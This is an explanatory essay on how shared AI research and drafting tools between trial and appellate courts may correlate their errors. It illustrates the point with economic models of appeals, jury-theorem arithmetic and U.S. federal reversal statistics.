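# Appellate review when trial and appellate judges use the same AI tools

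## What an appeal reviews, and what it means for two courts to share an AI tool

An appeal is a request that a higher court review a lower court's decision. The trial court, which many countries call the court of first instance, decides a case first, and the appellate court reviews that decision at a party's request. Appeals help keep the law uniform across trial judges, and they also correct mistakes. Error correction here means the number of wrong rulings that appellate judges correct minus the number of right rulings that they overturn.

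Since 2023, judges at every level have begun to use generative AI for research, summaries and drafts, and in some court systems trial and appellate judges use the same product or the same underlying model. Much of an appeal's value comes from having a second court examine the case separately. How well can appeals still correct errors when both courts use the same AI tools?

### One case, from verdict to appeal

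Sharon Russell was a nursing student at Salve Regina College in Rhode Island. The college pressed her to lose weight, and in her junior year she signed a "contract" that let her stay only if she attended a weekly weight-loss programme and lost at least two pounds a week. She attended but did not lose the weight, and in 1985 the college asked her to withdraw. She finished her training elsewhere, a year late, and sued.

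A federal trial court heard the case but had to apply Rhode Island's contract law. Much depended on whether the doctrine of substantial performance covered a student's contract with her college. Under that doctrine, a party who has done most of what a contract requires can still hold the other side to it. Rhode Island's highest court had applied the doctrine only to construction contracts. The trial judge concluded that it would extend the doctrine to the student's contract, partly because eighteen and a half years as a state trial judge had given him "a feel" for what that court would do. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes this remark in *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991). The trial judge instructed the jury accordingly, and it awarded the student, Russell, $30,513.40 plus interest.

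The college appealed. A losing party in the federal courts may appeal as of right once the trial court has made a final decision, which normally resolves the whole case (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Courts of Appeals*, 2026). A few interim orders, such as the grant or refusal of an injunction, can be appealed earlier. In a civil case, a party has 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal, or 60 if the federal government is a party (U.S. Code, *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*).

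Appellate judges work from the record (the filings, exhibits and transcripts from the trial court), the trial judge's reasons, and both sides' written arguments, called briefs. They hear no witnesses and take no new evidence, and the appellant has to show a legal error that affected the decision, according to the U.S. Courts website. The other side argues that the trial court was right or that its error was too small to matter, according to the Judicial Learning Center's student guide. The judges decide some cases on the briefs alone. In others, lawyers also argue before them, usually for about 15 minutes a side, according to the judiciary's page on *Appeals*.

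The judges can then affirm the judgment, which leaves it standing, reverse it, which overturns it, or modify it. They can also vacate it, which cancels it without substituting the opposite result. They can remand the case, which sends it back to the lower court for more work. Orders often combine these. For example, an appellate court that finds the trial judge used the wrong legal test may vacate the judgment and remand so that the judge can apply the right one.

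The First Circuit, the federal appellate court for that part of New England, decided Russell's case twice. In 1989 it affirmed, deferring to the local judge's reading of state law. In March 1991 the Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back, holding that appellate judges must decide questions of state law for themselves. Three First Circuit judges then considered the question afresh in *Russell v. Salve Regina College* (1991). They reviewed the Rhode Island cases, including one about wallpapering an office in which the state's highest court had faulted a trial judge for leaving substantial performance out of the jury's instructions. They also consulted a standard treatise that applies the doctrine to contracts of all kinds. They reached the same conclusion as the trial judge, and Russell kept her verdict.

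That agreement is some reason to trust the answer, because one court relied on long experience of the state's courts and the other on reading precedents. If both had put the question to the same software and received the same answer, their agreement would have given Russell and the college much less reason to trust it.

### How closely appellate judges look

The 1989 and 1991 decisions differ in their standard of review, the rule that sets how much the appellate court defers to the trial court on a given kind of question. Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), a student handout, ranks the standards from no deference to complete deference. Three of them apply to most questions in civil appeals from trial courts.

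Appellate judges review questions of law de novo, which means they decide them as if the trial judge had not ruled. Examples include the meaning of a consumer-credit statute and, in Russell's case, the scope of substantial performance.

Appellate judges review findings of fact for clear error. Suppose a trial judge finds that an offence involved a certain quantity of drugs. Appellate judges may overturn that finding only if they have a "definite and firm conviction" that it is mistaken, according to the guide to standards of review from the Ninth Circuit (2022), the appellate court for the western states. If the trial judge's account is plausible in light of the whole record, they must uphold the finding even if they would have weighed the evidence differently. The usual justification is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. The same deference applies when the findings rest on documents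 alone, though the justification is much weaker there.

Appellate courts review case management and other judgment calls for abuse of discretion. For example, a trial judge may dismiss a suit because a foreign court is a more convenient place to hear it. Appellate judges ask only whether the trial judge weighed the relevant factors unreasonably, not whether they would have kept the case themselves. A mistake of law is automatically an abuse of discretion, so the trial judge gets no deference on legal questions.

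Many questions mix law and fact, and the standard of review then depends on which predominates. In Google v. Oracle, a 2021 copyright case, the Supreme Court deferred to the jury on the underlying facts but decided for itself whether those facts amounted to "fair use".

If a trial judge relies on an AI model's wrong statement of the law, the appellate judges owe that statement no deference, and if they work independently they have a good chance of catching the error. If the trial judge relies on a model's wrong summary of the testimony, the appellate judges are looking for implausibility, and fluent machine-written text is usually plausible. Sharing a tool can therefore do the most damage in de novo review, where the second look was most independent, because review of the facts already offered much less protection against these errors.

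The law has a rough precedent for findings that the judge did not write, because trial judges sometimes adopt findings that one party's lawyers drafted. The Ninth Circuit still reviews these for clear error, but with "particularly close scrutiny". Lawyers disagree about whether AI drafts call for the same treatment or a new standard.

Appellate judges may find an error and still affirm. The harmless-error rule in the U.S. Code requires them to disregard errors that do not affect the parties' "substantial rights". A trial ruling that cites a nonexistent case can therefore survive if genuine authority supports the same result. Because an affirmance is a decision about the judgment, it is poor evidence that the trial court's reasoning was free of errors.

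Appellate courts in civil-law countries, where the law rests mainly on codes, may reopen the facts. In France, new judges decide the contested parts of the judgment again, on both fact and law, and the parties can submit new evidence. A further court, the Cour de cassation, then reviews only the law. Germany's approach falls between those of France and the United States. Its civil appellate courts start from the first court's findings, but must look again where specific indications cast doubt on whether those findings are correct or complete. An appellate judge who goes back through the file has more chances to catch a factual error, but also more reason to ask an AI tool to summarize the file.

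### What makes it a second look

In Russell's case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why it thought appellate judges decide legal questions more accurately than trial judges. They can give most of their attention to legal issues, whereas a trial judge must also run the trial. They get better briefs, because by then the lawyers know which questions matter. They also sit in panels, so they can test their views on one another. McCloud's *In Pursuit of Quality* (2024) describes the federal practice, in which three judges hear the argument together and discuss the case among themselves. Appellate judges are also different people from the trial judge, and this difference is more basic than any of the others.

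The value of these advantages is less settled than the doctrine implies. In *Universal De Novo Review*, Oldfather (2009) calls the rule of no deference on law "as unexamined as it is familiar" and finds that lawyers usually respond to it with only a vague suggestion that appellate judges are more competent. Russell's case could support either view, since the panel's fresh review changed nothing.

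Written reasons are another safeguard. A judge who has to set out an argument step by step may find that a step is missing, and the losing party can see what to attack. But written reasons are not always required. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, Milner's survey of court rules, found that nine of the 42 American states with an intermediate appellate court allow it to decide appeals with no writing at all. An appeal to the intermediate court is the only one most litigants in state courts get.

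A legal mistake that an appeal fails to correct can become a rule that trial judges have to follow in later cases, because a published decision of a federal appellate court binds every federal trial court in its region and generally binds later panels of the same court. The Supreme Court could overturn such a decision, but it heard argument in only 73 cases in its 2024 term. In fiscal 2024, the twelve regional appellate courts published 3,369 precedential opinions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

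AI can weaken these safeguards even when they formally remain in place. Three judges who have all read the same AI summary have less to disagree about. Opposing briefs are also a weaker safeguard if both sides' lawyers used the same research tool and it left out the same case.

### Language models and legal research products

A language model is an AI system that answers questions and writes prose. It is first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, a process that adjusts its internal numerical settings. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers. It writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. What it learned about the law in training is spread through its numerical settings rather than stored as a collection of cases it can look up.

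That is why a model working alone can produce a fabricated citation, which is an invented case, quotation or fact presented as real. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, court and year, and a model trained on many of them can fill in the pattern convincingly whether or not the case exists. *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (Browning, 2025) recounts how two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, filed a brief citing seven nonexistent cases from the chatbot ChatGPT, which they had mistaken for a free legal research database. The airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases.

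Appellate courts have also received such filings. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, a Missouri appeal decided in 2024, a man without a lawyer filed a brief that cited 24 cases. Only two were real, and neither supported the point he cited it for. The judges dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

Legal research products add a search step to help prevent this. The judge types a question, the software searches a database of real decisions and statutes, and the language model receives the passages found and writes an answer that cites them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes wholly invented cases rarer and lets the reader click through to check the sources. The remaining errors are harder to spot. The search may miss the decision that controls the question or return one that a later court has overruled. The model may also misstate what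 a real case decided, as happened with the two genuine citations in the Missouri brief. Someone has to read the case to find that kind of error, whereas a lookup exposes an invented case in seconds.

### Four ways to share a tool

A shared tool is an AI product, underlying model or research database that both the trial and the appellate court use. The danger is that the two courts will make the same mistakes. Error correlation measures how much more often two decision-makers are wrong on the same cases than they would be by chance, from 0 if their errors are independent to 1 if they always err together. It depends a good deal on exactly what the courts share, since "the same AI" can mean several things.

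A trial judge and an appellate judge may use the same AI research assistant. If they ask it the same question, their answers come from the same model, which uses the same search engine and collection of cases and follows the same background instructions from the vendor. If the search misses the controlling case for one judge, it will probably miss it for the other. Their answers can still differ, because the judges may word the question differently, a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and the vendor may have replaced the model between the judgment and the appeal.

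The two courts may also use different products built on the same underlying model, since several vendors can build on one developer's system. The products search differently, so a case that one overlooks may turn up in the other. But if the model tends to misread a certain kind of contract clause, it is likely to do so in both products. This overlap is easy to miss because a product's name may not show whose model it uses.

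Courts may instead share only the legal database. Judges at both levels were searching the same commercial databases long before generative AI. If the publisher has left out a decision, or marked an overruled case as good law, two different models can repeat the mistake. But a reliable shared database is also the best safeguard against fabricated citations. Browning notes that the first court order on the subject, issued in 2023 by Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, required lawyers who used AI drafting to certify that a person had checked the text against printed reports or traditional databases.

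Finally, an AI-written draft can reach the appellate court even if that court doesn't use AI. If a trial judge signs a ruling that a model largely wrote, that ruling's choice of issues, selection of facts and account of the precedents are among the first things the appellate judges read. The losing side has a strong motive to attack the ruling's mistakes, but can attack only the ones it notices. If the appellate judges then use the same model to summarise or check the ruling, the model is reviewing its own work, and unless the trial judge disclosed its role in the draft, perhaps nobody involved in the appeal will know.

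## Theory: what a second look adds when both courts tend to make the same mistakes

A legal system that wants fewer wrong rulings could spend all its money on better trials and have no appeals. Economists who study courts have therefore asked what an appeal offers that a more careful trial does not. Much of their answer concerns the losing party, who often knows something about whether the ruling was wrong.

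### Why the losing party decides whether to appeal

Extra care at trial costs money in every case, whereas an appellate court hears only the cases brought to it. Shavell (1995) uses this difference in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* to argue that appellate judges can correct many mistakes while hearing few cases, if the people who appeal are mostly the victims of mistakes. The argument also explains why losing parties start appeals, rather than higher courts picking trial rulings to inspect.

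Suppose a party has lost $100,000, and appellate judges overturn 90% of the wrong rulings that reach them and 10% of the right ones. An appeal is worth $90,000 on average to a party whom the trial court wronged and $10,000 to a party who deserved to lose. If an appeal costs $30,000, only the wronged party will appeal. If it costs $5,000, both will, but the state can deter the undeserving party by adding a $25,000 court fee. If it costs $120,000, neither will, but a $90,000 subsidy would lead only the wronged party to appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the general condition for only wronged parties to appeal: the cost of appealing, after any fee or subsidy, must lie between an appeal's value to an undeserving party and its value to a wronged one.

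Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge who knows this can infer from the appeal itself that the trial court was wrong, and should reverse without reading the briefs. But once judges reverse everything, every losing party has a reason to appeal, and judges can no longer infer anything from an appeal. Schwartz also complained that Shavell let parties choose whether to appeal but took the cases arriving at trial as given. In his view, this understates what better trials could achieve and so makes appeals look more valuable than they are.

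Shavell answered that appellate judges are supposed to base their decisions on what happened at trial. The teachers of civil procedure he consulted agreed that citing the appeal itself as a reason for the decision would look unseemly and might even be reversible error. Schwartz had anticipated this answer and thought that rational judges would not follow such a rule. The dispute matters less outside the model, because some people surely appeal rulings that were right, so a judge can't infer much from the fact of an appeal.

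Cameron and Kornhauser (2005), in *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, let judges draw the inference that Shavell rules out. In their model, the defendant knows whether she is liable, and each court that hears the case either learns the truth or learns nothing. Suppose she rightly lost $100,000 at trial and an appeal costs $20,000. She gains from appealing only if the appellate judges fail to learn the truth, so she loses money on average if they learn it more than 80% of the time. In general, undeserving parties are deterred from appealing when the chance that the judges learn the truth exceeds 1 − c/d, where c is the cost of an appeal and d is the sum at stake. Above that threshold, only wronged parties appeal, so the judges can safely reverse even when they have learned nothing. Below it, some undeserving parties appeal too, and judges who have learned nothing can't tell them from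 wronged parties, so some errors survive.

A further level of appeal strengthens the effect. A party who deserves to lose has little reason to appeal, because the other side will probably appeal a win to the next court up. Cameron and Kornhauser describe the two sides as policing each other's improper appeals. In an earlier version of the model, where the trial leaves both sides fully informed, the accuracy of the lower courts didn't matter as long as the highest court was good enough. If the plaintiff may still be uninformed after the trial, the lower courts also have to reach some minimum quality. A trial judge who can't tell who is right should then rule against the defendant, even if the defendant is probably not liable, because the defendant knows the truth and will appeal if wronged.

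The model assumes that the appellate court's chance of learning the truth does not depend on why the trial court missed it. A shared tool undermines this assumption, because a search that missed the controlling case at trial will probably miss it again on appeal. Appellate judges may therefore be well above the threshold in ordinary cases but far below it in cases the trial court got wrong.

### What agreement between judges is worth

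The mathematics of combining opinions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Three judges who are each right two-thirds of the time are all right in 8 cases out of 27, and exactly two are right in another 12, so the majority is right in 20 out of 27, or about 74%.

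Levmore, in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, asks whether appeals need three judges to get this benefit. With the same figures, two judges agree in five cases out of nine, and when they agree they are right 80% of the time. When they disagree, a third judge has to break the tie and is right only two-thirds of the time, no better than one judge alone. Levmore concludes that in most appeals a single judge should review the trial court's ruling, and a second should join only if the first wants to reverse. The trial judge's view also counts, so the case is then decided two to one. If the errors are independent, this procedure is right 74% of the time, the same as a panel of three that ignores the trial judge, and it uses about 1.4 appellate judges per case.

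The saving comes from stopping as soon as two judges agree, so it depends on how reliable their agreement is. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree in 78% of cases instead of 56%, but when they agree they are right only 71% of the time. At a correlation of 1, they always agree and are right 67% of the time, the same as one judge. A higher correlation would therefore make the courts look more consistent while giving litigants less reason to trust them.

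American law treats agreement between courts as evidence. *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (Vermeule, 2011) describes the "two-court" rule, under which the U.S. Supreme Court typically accepts findings of fact on which the trial and appellate courts agree. The rule makes good sense if the two courts reached the finding separately, but if both took it from one AI summary of the record, the Supreme Court would be giving extra weight to a finding that had only one source.

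Judges can make the same errors without talking to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but does not make their errors independent, because they may all have heard the same lying witness or learned the same misleading concepts. One voter's mistake then makes it more likely that the others were misled too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that real voters "notoriously" violate Condorcet's assumption of independence. They prove, under assumptions they consider more defensible, that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible at any size. Adding voters does not correct for misleading evidence that they all share.

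Adding judges can even make a wrong decision more likely. On a question where the common source misleads most people who consult it, each judge may be right only 40% of the time. If the judges' remaining errors are independent, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

Human judges' errors have never been fully independent, because judges attended similar law schools and read the same casebooks. Vermeule notes that a patient who consults twelve doctors gains little if their training gave all twelve the same false belief. He also cites a review of laboratory experiments on numerical estimates, in which accuracy usually stopped improving after three to six opinions. An error correlation of zero is therefore a benchmark, and the realistic question is how much a shared tool adds to the correlation that common training already produces.

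Copying is another source of correlation, and appeals are exposed to it because appellate judges read the trial judge's ruling before they decide. In a standard model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group has an "opinion leader", and every other member copies the leader's judgment with some probability. If three judges are each right two-thirds of the time, and two of them each copy the third half the time, the majority is right in about 68.5% of cases. Copying at that rate removes three-quarters of the advantage that three independent judges would have over one.

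Vermeule gives two remedies for the second decision-maker copying the first. The institution can show the second everything the first one knew, or it can hide the first opinion. Appeals rely on disclosure, since appellate judges receive the whole record. Neither remedy helps against mistakes that come from common training, which the second decision-maker would make without ever hearing the first opinion. A shared AI model creates the same problem, because an appellate judge who put the trial ruling aside and asked the same model could still get the trial judge's wrong answer.

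Vermeule leaves reversals by higher courts out of his analysis because they change a decision that has already taken effect, but his point about correlation applies to them as well. He also retells an example from Krishna Ladha's 1992 work on correlated votes. Three experts, each right 80% of the time, can't be certain of the right answer under any voting rule. If two people who are right only 30% of the time join them, the majority of the five can always be right. The five cast an average of three correct votes (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3), so if the newcomers tend to be right when the experts are wrong, there can be three correct votes every time. Courts couldn't be staffed this way, but the example shows that a reviewer's usefulness depends heavily on which mistakes they make, and that a court choosing software for its appellate judges should look at more than each product's accuracy.

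### How correlation reduces error correction

A small calculation shows what happens to appeals as the correlation rises. Suppose each court, judging for itself, gets a share e of cases wrong, and let r be the error correlation. If their errors were independent, both courts would be wrong in a share e² of cases. Correlation adds r × e(1 − e) to that overlap. It follows that when the trial court was wrong, the appellate court is also wrong with probability

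e + r(1 − e),

and when the trial court was right, the appellate court is wrong with probability

e(1 − r).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 trial rulings are wrong. Losing parties appeal 50 of the 100 wrong rulings and 150 of the 900 right ones, so they recognise errors better than chance, as Shavell assumed, but far from perfectly. These figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Error correlation r | Wrong rulings corrected | Right rulings overturned | Total reversals | Wrong rulings left |
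|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With independent errors, appeals reduce the 100 wrong rulings by a net 30. The net reduction falls to 15 at r = 0.5 and to zero at r = 1. It is proportional to 1 − r. With correlated errors, appellate judges also overturn fewer right rulings, but here that benefit is smaller than the loss from correcting fewer wrong ones.

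For any number of rulings N, the net correction is

N × e(1 − e) × (1 − r) × (a − b),

where a is the share of wrong rulings that losing parties appeal and b is the share of right ones. In the example a is one-half and b one-sixth. If the two shares were equal, appeals would correct nothing on balance, even with fully independent judges, because the judges would damage as many right rulings as they repaired wrong ones. Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, reach a matching result in a model where parties are equally likely to appeal either kind of ruling: the gain is the probability of an appeal multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two courts. When the appellate judges are no more accurate than the trial judge, all of the gain comes from the losing parties' choice of what to appeal.

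Appellate judges may well be more accurate than trial judges, at least on the law, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in Russell's case. If they err in 5% of cases and the trial court in 10%, 60 wrong rulings remain when the two courts' errors are independent, and about 71 remain when the correlation is 0.5. Correlation still leaves more wrong rulings in place, but a more accurate appellate court keeps some of its value however closely its errors track the trial court's.

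The reversal rate is a poor guide to how many wrong rulings remain. In the example, it falls from 30% of appeals to 15% when the correlation between the courts' errors rises from 0 to 0.5. It would also fall to 15% if the courts stayed independent and both cut their error rates from 10% to a little over 4%. The higher correlation leaves 85 wrong rulings, while the lower error rates leave about 29. No one could tell from the court's statistics alone which change had occurred, and a court that had just bought an AI system for all its judges would be tempted to assume that error rates had fallen.

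So far the calculation has held the number of appeals fixed, which makes correlated courts look better than they are. In the earlier example of a party who lost $100,000, with a 10% error rate and independent courts, an appeal was worth $90,000 if the trial court had wronged the party and $10,000 if the party deserved to lose. At r = 0.8, those values fall to $18,000 and $2,000. If an appeal costs $30,000, even wronged parties no longer appeal. A subsidy could bring them back, but the public would be paying for appeals that correct fewer than one in five wrong rulings. Shavell (2010) argues that an appeal is worth its cost to society only if the chance of reversal exceeds a threshold, and that when the chance is only modestly above it, the court should first decide whether to take the case. High correlation could push many deserving appeals below that threshold.

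### When a shared tool still lowers the total

The best argument for letting both courts use the same AI is that it may prevent so many trial errors that appeals have fewer to correct. Suppose the tool cuts each court's error rate from 10% to 4% but raises the error correlation to 0.8, and that losing parties still appeal half of the wrong rulings and one-sixth of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, the trial court now makes 40 errors instead of 100. Appeals reduce that number by fewer than 3, after subtracting the right rulings they wrongly reverse. About 37 errors remain, roughly half of the 70 that remained with independent courts and no AI.

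A smaller improvement would also be enough. At the same correlation of 0.8, the shared tool does as well as the old system once it lowers the error rate to about 7.5%. Vermeule points out more generally that the more accurate the first decision-maker is, the less a second one can add. Someone who cares only about the number of wrong outcomes should accept weaker appeals in exchange for much better trials.

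Other arrangements are possible, however, and keeping AI away from the appellate judges is not obviously the best of them:

| Who uses an AI tool | Wrong at trial | Net correction on appeal | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither court, independent errors | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Both courts, same tool, r = 0.8 | 40 | 2.6 | 37 |
| Trial court only, independent errors | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Both courts, separate tools of equal quality, independent errors | 40 | 12.8 | 27 |

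If only the trial court has the tool, the appellate judges still err 10% of the time. They correct 18 wrong rulings but reverse 16 right ones, so the final rulings are slightly less accurate than when both courts share a tool. Deference would help, since judges who reverse only when they are sure will reverse fewer right rulings. But appellate judges owe the trial judge no deference on questions of law, and there an independent reviewer who is much less accurate than the trial court adds little.

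Two equally good tools with independent errors would leave the fewest wrong rulings. Testing would have to show whether courts can buy such a pair, because products built on different models may still make similar mistakes. Even if their errors had a correlation of 0.4, separate tools would leave about 32 errors, fewer than a shared tool would.

A total of 37 errors also doesn't show how they are distributed across cases. Tired or hurried judges make many kinds of mistakes, and another judge may decide the next similar case correctly, but a model that misreads a certain contract clause may misread it for everyone. Suppose 30 of the 37 errors occur in 50 cases about that clause. The courts would then be very accurate in other cases but wrong in most of those 50. Appeals in those 50 cases would rarely help, because the correlation between the two courts' errors on this question is close to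 1, whatever the average across all questions.

If the appellate court affirms one of those rulings in a published opinion, the misreading becomes binding precedent and stays binding after the vendor repairs the model. Later rulings that apply the precedent will count as correct because they follow the law as the appellate court stated it, so the measured error rate would fall. Random human mistakes can also become precedent, but lawyers can point to the conflict when courts make opposite mistakes in similar cases, and there is no such conflict when every court makes the same mistake.

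Vermeule recalls an older common-law practice in which a rule became binding only after several decisions had agreed on it. He proposes that the U.S. Supreme Court require two successive decisions before a precedent binds. Waiting for a second decision would give lawyers time to find an error, but the wait would help much less if the judges in the later case consulted the same AI model as the judges in the earlier one.

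### When lawyers and trial judges consult the same model

An appellate court can correct only the rulings that someone appeals. A lawyer whose client has lost may now give the ruling to a language model and ask whether an appeal is worthwhile. If the trial judge relied on the same model for a mistaken statement of the law, the model's answer may well be that the ruling is sound, and the client then doesn't appeal.

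In the calculation, this lowers a, the share of wrong rulings that losing parties appeal. Suppose the correlation between the courts is 0.5 and lawyers who trust the model appeal only 25 of the 100 wrong rulings instead of 50, while still appealing 150 of the right ones. The net correction falls from 15 to fewer than 4, and about 96 wrong rulings remain. If they appealed fewer than one in six of the wrong rulings, appeals would introduce more errors than they corrected. A record of reversals would not show the lost corrections, because it leaves out rulings that were never appealed.

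AI tools can also make appeals more useful by widening the gap between a and b. Someone without a lawyer may not know that a ruling contains an error, and a model that makes different mistakes from the trial judge's model could help them find it. It might also discourage hopeless appeals. For this purpose, the independence of the lawyers' tools matters as much as that of the appellate judges' tools.

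Trial judges respond to the prospect of an appeal. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) models a judge who has personal reasons to depart from the correct decision but wants to avoid an appeal. Suppose the correct award is $100,000, the judge would like to give $150,000, and an appeal costs each side $10,000. The defendant would gain by appealing any award above $110,000, so the judge stops there. The threat of review improves the ruling even though no one appeals. In a fuller version of the model, appeals occur because judges sometimes misjudge what the parties will do.

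Shavell compares appeals with a system in which officials inspect rulings at random. Random inspection can also discipline judges, but it costs money even when they behave well, whereas litigants report bad rulings themselves. That advantage depends on litigants knowing when a ruling is wrong. If their lawyers' software misses the same errors as the judge's, random checks by people who work without such software would look better than they do in Shavell's comparison, because they would also cover rulings whose errors no one had noticed.

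Trial judges may also work less hard because another court will catch their mistakes. Feess and Sarel compare them to someone typing on a phone with auto-correct, which fixes most mistakes but occasionally ruins a message that was right. In their model, judges who know an appeal is possible take more care if their own work makes the appellate court more accurate by at least as much as it improves the original ruling. Otherwise, judges who care about the right result may leave the work to the appellate court, unless they are worried enough about the embarrassment of being reversed. A trial judge who accepts an AI draft because the appellate judges will check it is leaving the work to them, but can't rely on their check if they use the same model.

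The desire to avoid reversal can also spread a tool's mistakes to judges who would not have made them. Shavell points out that trial judges adjust to whatever the appellate court prefers, whether or not that is best for society. Suppose the correct award is still $100,000, but the appellate judges rely on a model that puts it at $130,000, and everyone knows this. If an appeal costs each side $10,000, only awards between $120,000 and $140,000 are safe from appeal. A cautious trial judge who would have awarded $100,000 will consult the model before ruling and award $120,000 instead, and neither side will appeal.

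## Court statistics: how often appeals succeed, and what reversal rates say about error

Courts publish reversal rates rather than error rates, because nobody knows the right answer in every case. A reversal rate is the share of appeals decided on the merits (their substance) in which the appellate court overturns the decision below. In the year to September 2025, the twelve regional federal appellate courts in the United States decided 24,318 cases on the merits and reversed in 1,845 of them, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*. The published reversal rate was 7.9%.

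Dividing one number by the other gives 7.6%. The published rate is higher because it leaves out requests that people make directly to an appellate court without appealing a ruling. Judges reversed in 1,711 of the 21,710 appeals. The table below compares the rates with those in the previous year's edition of U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*.

| Type of appeal | Decided on the merits, 2025 | Reversal rate, 2024 | Reversal rate, 2025 |
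|---|---|---|---|
| Private civil cases | 5,602 | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Civil cases involving the federal government | 1,363 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Criminal cases | 6,962 | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Federal agency decisions | 2,454 | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Prisoners' petitions | 4,681 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Bankruptcy | 648 | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| All appeals | 21,710 | 7.6% | 7.9% |

The overall rate was somewhat higher a decade earlier. *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities* (Stanzione, 2016) reported 8.6% for 2015, with individual courts ranging from 4.7% to 18.3%.

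Most reversal rates barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The bankruptcy and criminal rates changed more, each because of a single court. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, affirmed in 412 bankruptcy appeals in 2025 and reversed in one. The court received only 55 new bankruptcy appeals that year, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-1*, so most of the 412 presumably belonged to one batch of older, related cases. In the other courts, the bankruptcy reversal rate rose from 9.7% to 11.7%.

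### Pardons and the D.C. Circuit's 86.9%

The rise in criminal reversals came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appellate court for Washington, D.C. It reversed in 153 of 176 criminal appeals (86.9%), up from 20 of 66 (30.3%) the year before. Reversals probably don't measure error here, since that would mean trial judges got almost nine in ten of these cases wrong.

The likely cause is pardons. In January 2025 President Trump granted clemency to all of the more than 1,500 people charged over the January 6, 2021 attack on the U.S. Capitol, according to PBS's *DOJ moves to erase seditious conspiracy convictions of Oath Keepers, Proud Boys*. Some of them had appeals pending. In *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025), for example, the D.C. Circuit vacated the trial court's judgment without saying that the trial judge had made a mistake. It sent the case back with instructions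 to dismiss it as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

Orders like this can be counted as reversals because the federal courts' data do not separate "reversed" from "vacated" (Huang, 2011, *Lightened Scrutiny*). The table does not list reasons for the 153 reversals, so this explanation is inferred from the timing, the number of defendants and the wording of such orders. Some may have another cause, such as the Supreme Court's 2024 decision narrowing an obstruction charge brought in many of the Capitol cases.

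Without the D.C. Circuit, the national reversal rate in criminal cases fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.4%. The overall reversal rate rose from 7.6% to 7.9%, but it fell from 7.5% to 7.2% if only that court's criminal appeals are left out. The headline figures would therefore suggest the wrong direction of change to anyone using them to study whether appeals became more or less effective as judges took up AI.

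Smaller distortions of this kind are probably common. In 2015 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had a reversal rate of 68.2% in bankruptcy cases. A spokesperson for the federal courts told Stanzione that an isolated case or set of cases might have affected the average.

### What counts as a reversal

The "affirmed" column in the federal table includes cases that appellate judges affirmed in part and reversed in part, such as one where they upheld the verdict but threw out the damages. Another 246 cases, which the judges sent back to the trial court or agency, appear in a separate column for remands. Adding those to the reversals would raise the 2025 reversal rate from 7.9% to 9.0%. The table doesn't list the number of partial reversals, so readers can't use it to calculate how often an appeal changed any part of a decision.

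*AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese dataset, uses nearly the opposite rule. It contains 10,000 civil cases, each pairing the trial judgment with the judgment on appeal, and was built to test AI models. It labels a case as reversed unless the appellate court both dismissed the appeal and upheld the original judgment, so a change to the damages alone would count as a reversal. Half of the cases are reversals, but this share does not measure how often appeals succeed in China.

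Chinese appellate courts review both the facts and the law on the points the parties appeal, and they can accept new evidence. In 4,519 of the 10,000 pairs, the appellate court had new information. A judge who overturns a ruling because of a recording the trial judge never heard corrects the outcome, but the trial judge may have decided correctly on the evidence available. AI tools could not have led both courts to make the same mistake about that recording, because only one court had it.

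In England and Wales, most civil appeals need a court's permission. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, a court can give it only if the appeal has a real prospect of success or there is some other compelling reason to hear it. American federal courts must take any proper appeal from a final judgment, however weak. Because English judges turn away many weak appeals at the permission stage, a higher success rate in England would not mean that English trial judges make more mistakes. In English criminal cases, the judges must allow an appeal against conviction if they think the conviction is "unsafe", which depends on the result as a whole, not only on whether the trial judge made a legal error.

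### Which rulings reach a decision on appeal

The federal appellate courts closed 40,411 cases in the year to September 2025. They closed 14,442 of them, more than a third, without ruling on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. An appeal can end this way if the appellant misses a deadline or the two sides settle. A party with a strong appeal may get a good settlement, and the trial court's mistake is then never counted as a reversal.

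This filtering is easier to see in state courts, because researchers there have followed cases from trial to appeal. The U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics and the National Center for State Courts collected data on civil trials that ended in 2001 in 46 large counties. *Revisiting Eisenberg and Plaintiff Success* (Heise and Wells, 2016) describes how researchers took the trial records from court clerks' offices and tracked appeals until April 2005. The data cover 8,038 trials and 1,204 appeals.

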